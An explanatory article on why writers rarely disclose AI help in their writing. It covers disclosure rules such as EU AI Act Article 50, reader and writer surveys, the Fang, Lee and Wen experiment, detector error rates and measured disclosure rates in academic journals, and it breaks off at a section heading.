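# Why writers rarely disclose AI assistance

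## What does it mean to disclose AI help, and when is it left to the writer?

Disclosing AI help means telling readers that a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) helped produce a text. Some laws, journals and websites require this, but in most everyday writing the choice is left to the writer. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) observe that few writers regularly disclose AI use.

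In an ordinary case, a woman who blogs about her town has a page of notes from a meeting about the council's plan to close the library. She pastes them into a chatbot, asks for eight hundred words, cuts a third of the result, rewrites the opening, checks the dates against the council's minutes and publishes the post under her own name. Her readers see a headline, her name and a date, but no mention that a chatbot wrote most of the sentences.

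She could add a line at the foot: "I used AI for this post." This is disclosure in Fang and Lee's sense, which covers only whether AI had a part in the writing. Attribution, or credit, also describes what the AI did and how much of the work that was. Here it might read: "A chatbot drafted this from my notes. I rewrote the opening and checked the facts." The short line would be true for almost any amount of help, from a chatbot fixing her commas to a whole draft pasted in unread. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls such statements "often true but weak", because a reader cannot tell from them whether AI shaped the argument or checked the grammar, or whether the author verified anything.

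Attribution is also separate from ownership. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) uses "attribution" for the visible recognition an author receives, and "ownership" for legal rights over a work or a person's feeling that it is theirs. The blogger may feel that the post is entirely hers because the notes, opinions and cuts were hers, or she may sign it without feeling that way. Her signature doesn't tell readers which is true.

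As it stands, the post looks much like ghostwriting, which means publishing text that someone else wrote without naming them. The word fits loosely, since a chatbot has no career or reputation that a missing credit could hurt. Researchers have had to test whether writers treat chatbots and human ghostwriters alike.

Suppose a reader leaves a comment asking a blogger whether she wrote a post with ChatGPT. If she says yes, her earlier silence was passive non-disclosure: she didn't bring up her AI use, but she admits it when asked. If she denies it, that is active concealment. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, but their questions didn't fully separate the two. They asked people whether they would leave their AI use unmentioned, and separately whether they would prefer to hide it even from someone who asked. A person who would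 lie when asked can agree with both statements. When the task was a personal message, 92% agreed with the first and 70% with the second, so at least 62% agreed with both. The study's figures for passive non-disclosure therefore include many people who would also conceal their AI use.

The post has no disclosure line, perhaps because she decided against one, meant to add one and forgot, or thought the help too small to mention. That last view is reasonable for some kinds of help. AI assistance covers everything from corrected spelling to a complete draft, and few people think corrected spelling calls for a notice. In the survey by He and colleagues, the 77 employees who pictured an AI partner rated how much credit it deserved on a scale from −3 (none at all) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (sole authorship). Spelling and grammar corrections averaged −2.74. An AI that wrote most of the text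 averaged +0.59, which the researchers class as primary authorship. By that standard, the AI's help with the library post was far too large to count as minor. People can reasonably disagree about rewording and reorganising, which fall between correcting spelling and writing most of the text. The research-ethics scholars Resnik and Hosseini, whose proposal Xexéo describes, would base the decision on whether the use was intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work.

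A reader cannot tell these explanations apart, or rule out the simplest one, that the blogger never used AI.

### Where a rule decides

Academic publishing has the most rules. According to Xexéo, publishers and scholarly societies broadly agree that an AI tool cannot be an author, and that human authors are responsible for the text and must disclose relevant AI use. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) lets authors include AI-generated content if they disclose it fully. A society within the engineering body IEEE asks authors for more detail: the name of the system, the sections where they used it and the level of use. In March 2026 CNPq, Brazil's national research funder, issued a policy that requires researchers to declare any AI tool they use in any phase of a project, and its purpose. The policy also forbids them to submit AI-generated content as human work.

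Rules also exist in coursework, in paid work and on some platforms. The examples that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2024 include the University of Minnesota, which counted unreferenced AI text in an assignment as dishonesty, and the Canadian federal government, which told its employees to identify AI-generated content. The publishing platform Medium accepted AI-assisted stories but required a label. The marketplace Upwork required freelancers to tell clients about any use of AI in creating content, including in job proposals and direct messages. Platforms often revise their terms, so these examples show the kinds of rules that exist but may not be current.

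Under such a rule, writers often disclose their AI use to someone other than the reader. A student tells a teacher, and an Upwork freelancer tells a client. A freelancer who tells the client that a chatbot helped with an article has met the obligation, though the people who later read it on the client's website may never find out.

Most other writing has no such rule. If the blogger had posted her piece on Medium in 2024, she would have had to label it, but she doesn't have to on her own site. Disclosure is also voluntary for most emails, social media posts and fiction, meaning that no law, employer, publisher or platform requires it. Fang and Lee note that standards for giving credit are less clear in informal settings than in academic ones.

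Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required a clear label on some AI-generated or AI-manipulated text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers published text that aims to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. It falls on the person or organisation using the AI professionally. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

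The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude AI-generated fantasy novels from the disclosure duty, along with private correspondence, texts that circulate only inside an organisation, and advertising copy that makes no claims about things like health or safety. The duty also doesn't apply to students using AI for homework or to other people whose use is purely personal and non-professional.

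The library post is public and informs readers about a matter of public interest, a council's plan to close a library. If the blog is a hobby that earns nothing, though, the Act does not require its author to label the post. If she makes regular money from it, the Commission would count her as acting professionally, and she would have to label the post unless she qualifies for the exception for reviewed text. That exception has two conditions. First, a person must have reviewed the text, or an editor must have had real control over it. Second, someone must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and review the substance, which means at least checking the facts and not just correcting the spelling.

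She checked her dates, rewrote part of the draft and publishes in her own name, so she probably qualifies for the exception. The guidelines leave some doubt, because nearly all their examples of adequate review involve an institution: a newspaper's editor-in-chief, a research centre that peer-reviews its blog, a public official approving a safety warning. Their closest example of a text that does need a label is a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that nobody competent had reviewed. She would also lose the exception if she had the chatbot rewrite a substantial part of the post after checking it.

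The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the label is fairly clearly intended for text that reached the public without anyone properly examining it. A writer who drafts with a chatbot and then edits carefully is doing what the exception describes, so even in the EU, disclosure remains optional for a good deal of AI-assisted writing on public affairs.

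Article 50 also requires companies that make generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect, unless the AI only assists with standard editing. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. These marks don't replace the label, which readers must be able to see without special tools.

### Opinions, intentions and conduct

A researcher studying how people handle cases like the library post could ask them whether the blogger should have told her readers, ask what they would have done in the blogger's place, or look at what bloggers who used a chatbot published. These methods measure an opinion, an intention and an action, and a high figure for one is weak evidence about the others. Someone can sincerely believe that writers should disclose AI help, say that he would do so, and then post an AI-drafted paragraph without thinking to disclose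 it.

Conduct is the hardest to study, because researchers have to know that AI played a part in a text whose author hasn't said so. They can have people write with an AI tool in a study and see what they put on the byline. They can also count the disclosures in published texts and compare that count with an estimate, from detection software or surveys, of how many of the authors used AI. Asking people to recall what they did is a partial substitute. Zhang and colleagues asked 180 users of AI chatbots about times they had kept their use secret, which captured real events, but only those that people remembered and were willing to report.

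Much of the evidence on opinions and intentions comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers describe a situation to each participant, vary some of its details at random and compare the answers. He and colleagues, for example, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a document at work with a partner. The researchers chose at random whether the partner was "a colleague" or "an AI system", and which of three kinds of document they were writing. Because the two groups otherwise differed only by chance, a consistent gap between their answers can be attributed to the partner.

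*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports an experiment that assigned each participant the role of reader or writer, one of three purposes for the text, and a combination of four features of how the writer had used AI. Every version stated that no rule explicitly forbade AI, because the researchers did not want to put anyone in the position of breaking one. The answers therefore apply mainly to cases where using AI is allowed and the question is whether to mention it.

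The weakness of the method is that participants don't risk losing a reader or a job by their answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that some participants may never have done the task described, or would not have used a chatbot for it, and that the wording could sway the answers. They therefore rely more on comparisons between groups than on any single percentage. Their experiment ran in December 2023 and January 2024, about a year after ChatGPT's release, when using a chatbot to write was much less ordinary than it is now.

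Such comparisons are often reported as an odds ratio, which can be calculated from the same study's figures. Of 50 people who read about using a chatbot to look up general information, 20 (40%) agreed at least somewhat that they would not mention it. Of another 50 who read about using one for creative writing, 33 (66%) agreed. The odds of agreeing are the number who agreed divided by the number who did not, which is 20/30, or 0.67, for the first group and 33/17, or 1.94, for the second. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.9. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 would mean that agreement was less likely for creative writing.

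The share who would keep quiet rose from 40% to 66%, a 1.65-fold increase, so the odds ratio of 2.9 does not mean that nearly three times as many people would do so. The two measures are close only when the answer is rare. A rise from 4% to 6.6% is also a 1.65-fold increase, and its odds ratio is 1.7. With fifty people on each side, the 95% confidence interval around the 2.9 runs from roughly 1.3 to 6.6, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

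## How much do readers want to know, and do writers agree?

Most readers tell pollsters they want to know when AI helped produce what they read, though the size of the majority depends on whom the pollsters ask and what kind of help they describe. Fewer people see a need for disclosure when they answer as the writer, and nearly all of that difference comes from cases where the writer let the AI take the lead.

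### How strong the demand is

The highest figure comes from *New research* by Trusting News, a nonprofit that helps news organisations build trust with their audiences. In July and August 2024, ten organisations working with Trusting News, including the Associated Press and the Texas Tribune, collected more than 6,000 survey responses from their own audiences. Of the people who answered, 93.8% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, 2.9% did not and 3% were unsure. Over half wanted to know both how journalists had used AI and which tools they had chosen, and 87.2% thought it important to know why.

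Those respondents were not a random sample of news readers. According to The Journalist's Resource's *What U.S. audiences want newsrooms to disclose about their AI use*, several of the organisations found them through info boxes or pop-ups on their own websites. People who answer questions about AI on the site of an outlet they already read probably have stronger views than most people. Six thousand such answers give a precise figure for that kind of reader, but the figure for everyone else may be very different.

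Polls that try to represent the whole adult population mostly find smaller majorities. *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, by the polling company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025. It found that 71% favoured "requiring clear labels" on content that AI had generated or heavily modified, including 50% of all respondents who strongly favoured it. This is far below the Trusting News figure, but few people were opposed in either survey (2.9% in Trusting News's and 5.8% in Verasight's). The surveys differ mainly in how many people had no view. Verasight's respondents could say that they neither favoured nor opposed labels, or that they weren't sure, and 23% did. Some may also have liked the idea of labels but not of requiring them.

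In a larger and more recent poll, 86% of respondents thought companies and publishers should disclose AI-generated content, a figure between the two, according to the Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026). The media-monitoring company Meltwater and the pollster YouGov surveyed 9,869 adults in seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Singapore, between 26 February and 5 March 2026, according to the Daily Guardian's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*. Meltwater presented the results as advice to brands on how to win trust, so it had some commercial interest in a striking number.

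*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults. Its sample is probably the most representative, because Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. 76% of respondents called it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. But the question doesn't cover disclosure by writers, and reliable detection software would satisfy this wish as well as disclosure would.

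### Which kinds of help

Most of these questions concern AI-generated content or AI use in general, so the answers reveal little about the help writers use most casually, such as corrections or a suggested headline. Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen asked about such tasks one by one in a 2024 survey for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. YouGov ran it in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, 32% of people thought news organisations should disclose using AI to correct spelling and grammar, 35% to write a headline and 47% to write the text of an article. Only 5% thought none of the listed uses needed disclosure.

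Nearly everyone wants to be told about some uses of AI, but fewer than half asked to be told about this one, even when AI writes the article. Demand for disclosure is weakest where people are most comfortable with AI's help. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers the same six countries a year later, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting a journalist's spelling and grammar, but only 19% with an artificial presenter or author.

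Academic researchers draw similar lines. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) surveyed 109 computer scientists recruited through professional networks and university mailing lists. Each rated 21 research tasks on a scale from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary) for three levels of human involvement. The average rating was 2.95, almost exactly the middle. Respondents thought AI use should "usually" be disclosed for inventing a hypothesis or theoretical model, "sometimes" for drafting parts of a paper, and "rarely" for editing for readability, suggesting a structure or proposing a title. For every kind of task, they saw less need for disclosure when the human did most of the work and checked the AI's output closely. Because respondents both read and write papers, their ratings mix the two points of view.

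In *Attributing AI Authorship*, the legal scholars Avery, Abril and del Riego (2024) write that some people demand to know when and how far AI is an author, while others struggle to answer. They partly blame the lack of a shared format for disclosure, and propose a set of badges that would show whether AI helped with the research, the writing or the editing.

### What a wish to know is worth

A reader can tell a pollster that writers should disclose AI help without having to pay more for the text, read it more slowly or give up something she enjoys. Her answer therefore can't show how much she wants the information compared with other things, or whether she would act on it.

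Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* reports that, of 1,000 US adults surveyed in May 2026, 73.7% thought a campaign should always disclose when it uses AI to write or generate its messages. When asked how they would react to learning that a campaign had used AI for its websites, advertisements and canvassing scripts, 44.3% said it would make no difference to their support for the candidate. The two shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents wanted disclosure but also said that learning about the AI use would not affect their support.

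Someone can want campaigns to be open about using AI on principle, just as people support publishing politicians' expenses without planning to read them. A large majority for disclosure can therefore include many people who would treat the text the same either way. In its June 2025 survey, Pew asked people to imagine learning that AI had written a news article they had found informative. According to Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 36% said this would not change their view of the article, while 56% said they would like it less.

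Readers may also ask for information that makes them trust a text less. In a 2025 follow-up by Trusting News, 42% of news consumers said a disclosure had made them less likely to trust a story (WYSO, *People want journalists to say when they use AI*, 2026). In a laboratory study of 40 people, Prajod, Cools and colleagues found that about two-thirds preferred detailed disclosures, although those were the ones that lowered trust (*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 2026).

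The same study gives one reason to take the demand seriously. Participants could spend tokens, which they believed were limited, to see the source behind an article. They thought less of articles that carried a disclosure, but they also checked the source of those articles more often, and most often when the disclosure was detailed. With 40 participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

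### Do people ask more of others than of themselves?

In July 2026, Use.AI, a company that sells access to several AI models through one interface, published a survey that asked the same people about other people's disclosure and their own. It polled 7,200 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, the rest of Europe and Latin America. According to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, 54% said other people should disclose their use of AI, while 46% said they would not reveal AI's part in work under their own name.

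The Next Web calls this a contradiction, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so every respondent may have been consistent. The 54% who expect disclosure from others may all be willing to disclose their own AI use, and the other 46% may neither expect disclosure nor offer it. The poll could show a double standard only if Use.AI published how many people expect disclosure from others but would not disclose themselves. The company also did not say how it found its respondents, and it benefits when people come to see AI use as normal, so the poll is weak evidence about the size of either group.

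Academic psychologists have compared people's views of their own and others' AI use more carefully. Zoe Purcell led a study, published in the *British Journal of Psychology*, of tools that alter or generate text, speech or video. Setionago (2026) summarises its two experiments in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*. In the first, 477 UK adults rated the acceptability of both open use, where the tool makes its involvement known, and secret use. On a five-point scale, open use averaged 3.41 and secret use 2.72.

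The second experiment showed each of 765 US adults only one version. A participant might judge only her own open use, or only other people's secret use, according to an earlier preprint, *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (2023). With this design, the preference for openness almost vanished. Open use scored 56.87 out of 100 and secret use 53.62, a difference that was not statistically significant.

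The double standard in the article's title concerns how much people expect to use the tools. Participants in the second experiment rated others' likelihood of using them at 71 out of 100 and their own at 40. On acceptability they were, if anything, slightly more lenient towards others than towards themselves. Purcell's team collected its data in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot to write, so the exact scores probably don't hold today. The effect of the design still matters for reading polls, because people objected to secrecy much more when they could compare it with openness, and a question such as "should writers disclose?" leads people to make that comparison.

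Among professional writers, the sharpest divide is between those who use AI and those who don't. *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) analyses a survey commissioned by the ghostwriting company Gotham Ghostwriters, which drew 1,481 complete responses, 1,190 of them from writing professionals other than fiction authors. *What attitudes are different between AI users and nonusers?* (Bernoff, 2025) reports that 91% of the professionals who made little or no use of AI wanted labels on content that a writer had created with AI's help, compared with 25% of the most advanced users, who worked with AI every day on at least six kinds of task a week. The groups agreed more about text that AI had generated outright, which over half of each group wanted labelled.

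Bernoff's explanation is that heavy users know how many small, harmless uses AI has, and he doubts that people who never use it are well placed to decide what needs a label. Heavy users would also have to write the labels, which gives them a reason to think labels are unnecessary. The survey can't separate these explanations because the writers chose how much AI to use. Its sponsors also recruited respondents by sharing the link, so the percentages describe only the people who responded.

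### An experiment with both roles

For *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Jingchao Fang, Mina Lee and Victoria Wen avoided that problem by randomly assigning participants to answer as readers or writers. In August 2025 they recruited 823 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded 41 who did not finish, submitted twice or looked like bots, and 55 who failed attention checks, leaving 727.

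Each participant read one short scenario. The text in it was a school applicant's personal statement, a cover letter, a software tutorial, an article on American history, a science-fiction story or a travel blog post. The first two serve to evaluate the writer, the next two to teach and the last two to entertain. A participant in the reader's role might be the admissions officer reading the personal statement, and one in the writer's role the student writing it. The scenario then described how the writer had used AI, in terms of four features:

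- **Replaceability** is how far the writer could have produced a comparable text without AI.
- **Effort** is how much time and work the writer put in, even with AI's help.
- **Intentionality** is whether the writer had a concrete plan and steered the AI towards it, or let the AI take the lead.
- **Directness** is how much of the AI's text went into the final version with few or no changes. At the low end, the writer used it only as a reference.

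Each feature was either high or low, giving sixteen possible combinations. The researchers used eight, chosen so that they could still estimate each feature's effect separately. Participants answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The researchers offered no middle option, partly because people tend to choose the middle of a scale and partly because a writer either discloses or doesn't.

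They analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes. The table gives each feature's odds ratio, comparing its high level with its low one. The writers' column combines the effect for readers with the model's estimate of how much that effect differs for writers.

| Feature, at its high level | Odds ratio for readers | Odds ratio for writers |
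|---|---|---|
| Replaceability: could have done it without AI | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Effort: put in a lot of time and work | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Intentionality: had a plan and steered the AI | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| Directness: used much of the AI's text as it was | 2.56 | 2.27 |

As one would expect, copying much of the AI's text more than doubled the odds that people would call disclosure necessary, whichever role they had. Effort made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers because psychologists have found that people often value work by how much labour went into it.

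The result for replaceability may be reversed. The paper defines high replaceability as the case where the writer could have managed without AI, and concludes that people see more need for disclosure when the writer could not. However, its appendix lists the sentences that participants read under the opposite levels. The conclusion stands if this is only an error in the table, but if the researchers coded their data the same way, people saw more need for disclosure when the writer could have done the work herself.

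Readers and writers differed in how intentionality, or whether the writer steered the AI, affected their views on disclosure. When the writer had steered, readers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 71% lower, while writers were slightly more likely to call it necessary. Fang, Wen and Lee conclude that writers see less need to disclose when they let the AI lead, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that writers differ from readers, which is strong (p < 0.001). The writers' shift is 0.31 on the model's scale, and the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.28 either way, so it could easily be zero. It is safer to conclude that who steered the AI mattered a great deal to readers but not to writers.

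The purpose of the text had no detectable effect, but the estimates are imprecise, and a text meant for teaching could have up to about twice the odds of a text meant for evaluation. When participants explained their answers, 407 mentioned how the writer had used AI, and 129 mentioned the purpose of the text or the setting. One participant, who had read about a travel blog, thought a notice was unnecessary for "light entertainment".

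People's own values predicted their answers better than anything in the scenario. Each additional point on a five-point measure of how much someone values openness about AI use multiplied the odds of answering yes by about 8.5. Each point of confidence in using AI multiplied them by 0.6, which fits the divide that Bernoff found among professional writers. However, participants filled in these measures after judging the scenario, so those who had just called disclosure unnecessary may have played down how much they value it.

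### How large the gap is

The paper's headline result is that writers have 79.7% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. That figure is correct for one particular case. Because the model lets each feature affect readers and writers differently, the gap between them changes with the way the writer used AI. On the model's scale, the natural logarithm of the odds, the gap is

−1.593 + 0.447R − 0.177E + 1.547I − 0.119D

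where R, E, I and D stand for replaceability, effort, intentionality and directness, and each is 1 when the feature is high and 0 when it is low.

If all four are low, only the first number, −1.593, remains. Raising e to that power gives an odds ratio of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.50), which is the 79.7% reduction. This is a strange case, because the writer was unable to produce the text alone, put in little effort and let the AI take the lead, yet used its output only as a reference.

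If she steers the AI deliberately and nothing else changes, I becomes 1. The gap is then −1.593 + 1.547 = −0.046, an odds ratio of about 0.95, so readers and writers give almost the same answers.

Averaging across the eight combinations that participants judged gives a better overall figure. Each feature is high in half of them, so each letter takes the value 0.5. The gap is then −0.744, an odds ratio of about 0.48, and the standard errors suggest a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. If 60% of readers called disclosure necessary, an odds ratio of 0.48 would mean that about 42% of writers did, and an odds ratio of 0.20 would mean that about 23% did.

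Almost all of that average comes from one feature, whether the AI or the writer took the lead. Averaged over the other three features, the odds ratio between writers and readers is about 0.22 when the AI led and about 1.03 when the writer steered the AI. The researchers point out that participants imagining themselves as the writer may say yes because it sounds honest, so the experiment may understate the gap.

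The scenarios also gave readers information they rarely have. Real readers can't see whether a writer had a plan or let the chatbot choose one, so they can't use that to decide that a text needs no disclosure unless someone has already told them how the writer produced it.

The blogger steered the chatbot, since she gave it her own notes on the library and knew what she wanted the post to argue. These results suggest that readers and writers would mostly agree about whether her post needs a disclosure. If she had let the chatbot decide what to argue, readers would have seen much more need for one, but people imagining themselves in her place would have answered about the same.

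## How often do writers actually disclose?

As far as researchers can measure, most writers who use AI don't disclose it. At one group of medical journals that requires disclosure, researchers found it for fewer than a quarter of the texts that showed signs of AI writing. At American newspapers, they found it for about one in thirty. These rates are approximate because researchers can count disclosures but have to estimate AI use.

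### Estimating what writers have not declared

Researchers estimate undeclared use either by running detection software on each text or by tracking word frequencies across thousands of texts.

Pangram, the commercial detector behind several of the counts below, estimates the likelihood, from 0 to 100%, that AI wrote a text. It also labels the text human-written, AI-generated, or mixed, when some passages look human and others don't. A detector's score doesn't show what kind of help the writer had. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on manuscripts that cancer researchers had submitted to ten journals, and could not distinguish text that AI had composed from text it had only translated or edited.

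Detectors miss some AI writing, especially when a person used AI lightly or mixed its sentences with their own, so they probably undercount AI assistance overall. They also flag some human writing, which raises the count. Researchers measure how often this happens by running the detector on texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Evanko and Di Natale found 40 false alarms in 18,467 abstracts (0.22%). Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, found 5 in 5,029 opinion pieces (0.10%).

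These are low rates, but false positives matter a great deal when few writers use AI. If *p* is the share of texts that contain AI writing, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human texts that it flags by mistake, then

share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 100 of 10,000 articles contain AI writing, a mediocre detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would flag 90 of the 100 and 198 of the other 9,900. From those 288 flags, a researcher would conclude that 2.9% of the articles used AI, when the truth is 1%. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles would be human-written.

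The same mistake makes writers look more secretive than they are. Suppose half of the AI users disclosed their use, so that 45 of the 90 correctly flagged articles carry a notice. The researcher finds 45 notices among 288 flagged articles and reports a disclosure rate of 16% instead of 50%, because the other 198 articles were written by people who never used AI and had nothing to disclose. With a false-positive rate of 0.22%, the detector would flag only 22 human articles, and the reported rate would be 40%. The error also shrinks as AI use spreads. If 3,000 of the 10,000 articles contained AI writing, even the mediocre detector would give a disclosure rate of about 48%.

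So false positives are a minor problem for the cancer journals, where the detector flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024. At a false positive rate of 0.22%, no more than about 26 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts would be mistakes. False positives are a larger problem for news stories in the biggest national papers, where Russell and colleagues found AI writing in only 0.7%. If the detector errs as often there as it did on old opinion pieces, about one flagged story in seven is a mistake. Tests on old texts may also make the detectors look slightly more accurate than they are, since people who read a lot of chatbot prose may now write more like it.

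Word-frequency methods estimate how much of a collection of texts is AI-written, without judging any single text. They work because chatbots use certain words much more often than people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "intricate" makes up 1 in 10,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 11 in 10,000 in AI-written ones. If this year's abstracts contain 3 in 10,000, a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text would explain it. The real method finds the mixture that best fits the frequencies of all the adjectives at once. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a method of this kind on 1,121,912 papers and preprints.

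He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, used changes in vocabulary to estimate AI use in 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025. They acknowledge that this method can mistake the formulaic style of some technical fields, or the habits of people writing in a second language, for AI text. It would also go wrong if scientists began to use words like "intricate" more often for reasons unrelated to AI. He and Bu checked their results by projecting word frequencies forward from 2021 and 2022 and measuring how far later papers departed from the projection. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.98, but both depend on changes in vocabulary, so they could share the same errors. The correlation with results from ZeroGPT, an AI detector, was lower, at 0.66.

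Estimates of AI use in papers can differ widely between teams. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers analysed by one of its researchers had at least one passage that Pangram classed as AI-written. Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026), in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, cite a figure of nearly 90% for orthopaedic papers. Orthopaedic researchers are unlikely to be seven times as keen on AI as other medical researchers, so much of the difference probably comes from the tools and from how much AI text a paper needs before it counts.

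### Journals that require disclosure

Academic journals are a useful test because most of them require authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu looked up the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that 3,556 (70%) required disclosure, while 1,529 had no policy that they could identify. Another 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure.

They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023 for disclosures of AI use in writing. They searched by keyword first, then used a language model to discard papers that had used AI in the research but not in the writing. They found disclosures in 76 papers, or about 0.1%.

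That figure is a share of all the papers, including those written without a chatbot. More than half of the papers came out in 2023, and many of those must have been written before ChatGPT existed. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

He and Bu also estimated that in the first quarter of 2025, one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) presents this ratio next to the 76 papers, as if it covered the whole period. If it did, 76 disclosures would imply about 3,040 AI-assisted papers, or 4% of the sample. For the first quarter of 2025 alone, the implied share is 0.43% × 40, or about 17%.

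The ratio is also imprecise. He and Bu had only 4,513 full texts from 2025, so the 0.43% represents fewer than 20 disclosures. With so few, chance alone could have put the ratio anywhere from roughly one in 25 to one in 65. The 17% is an estimate for the papers as a group, so nobody can tell from it which papers used AI without disclosing it.

The search may have missed some disclosures too. A few journals collect them in a cover letter or the submission system, where readers never see them. The patterns He and Bu used to find sections would match the heading "AI declaration" but not "Declaration of AI use", although the search could still have picked up the text under such a heading as part of a neighbouring section.

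Smaller counts found higher rates, but all were far below the likely level of use. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers one specialty, and *Lexical Diffusion* covers a single ophthalmology journal. Two publishers of medical journals have also counted how authors answered when required to say, on submitting a manuscript, whether they had used AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers the JAMA Network, and *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers the BMJ Group.

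| Source | Texts | Where authors disclosed | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers in many fields, 2023 to 2025 | In the paper | 0.1% |
| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | 2,046 research articles | In the paper | 2.5% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | 633 research articles, January 2024 to May 2026 | In the paper | 4.4% |
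| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions to 13 journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | In answer to the journal's question | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to 49 journals, April to November 2024 | In answer to the journal's question | 5.7% |

The JAMA Network's disclosure rate rose during the study from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. Its editors later extended the count to more than 105,000 manuscripts, up to October 2025 (MedPage Today, 2026). *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* reports a highest rate of 6%. Roy Perlis, who led the count, told MedPage Today that AI use is "absolutely underreported".

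He is very likely right, though the evidence from these two publishers is indirect. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. Those surveys cover any use, so they would include a researcher who once asked a chatbot to explain a statistical test but wrote every paper unaided.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes the ten journals that Evanko and Di Natale studied, has better evidence because it can compare its detector results for submitted manuscripts with what the authors declared. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports, quoting *Nature*, that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it. This is still far more than one in 40, probably partly because a publisher can see what authors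 declare on submission, while He and Bu could see only what reached print.

Whichever ratio is closer to the truth, the lack of a rule can't be the only reason writers don't disclose AI use. The AACR's journals had a rule, and at least three-quarters of their authors who used AI still didn't disclose it. Other reasons probably include fear of how editors will react and doubt about what the rules cover.

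It is less clear how much difference journal policies made. Times Higher Education reports that disclosure rates were similar at journals with and without a policy, but the statistical test He and Bu describe compares growth in AI use at the two kinds of journal, and found no significant difference. On disclosure, they report that two-thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with a policy. About 70% of the journals had one, so this is roughly the share to expect if policies had no effect, provided the papers were spread fairly evenly across the journals. But He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect papers that took months to publish.

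### Texts that few rules cover

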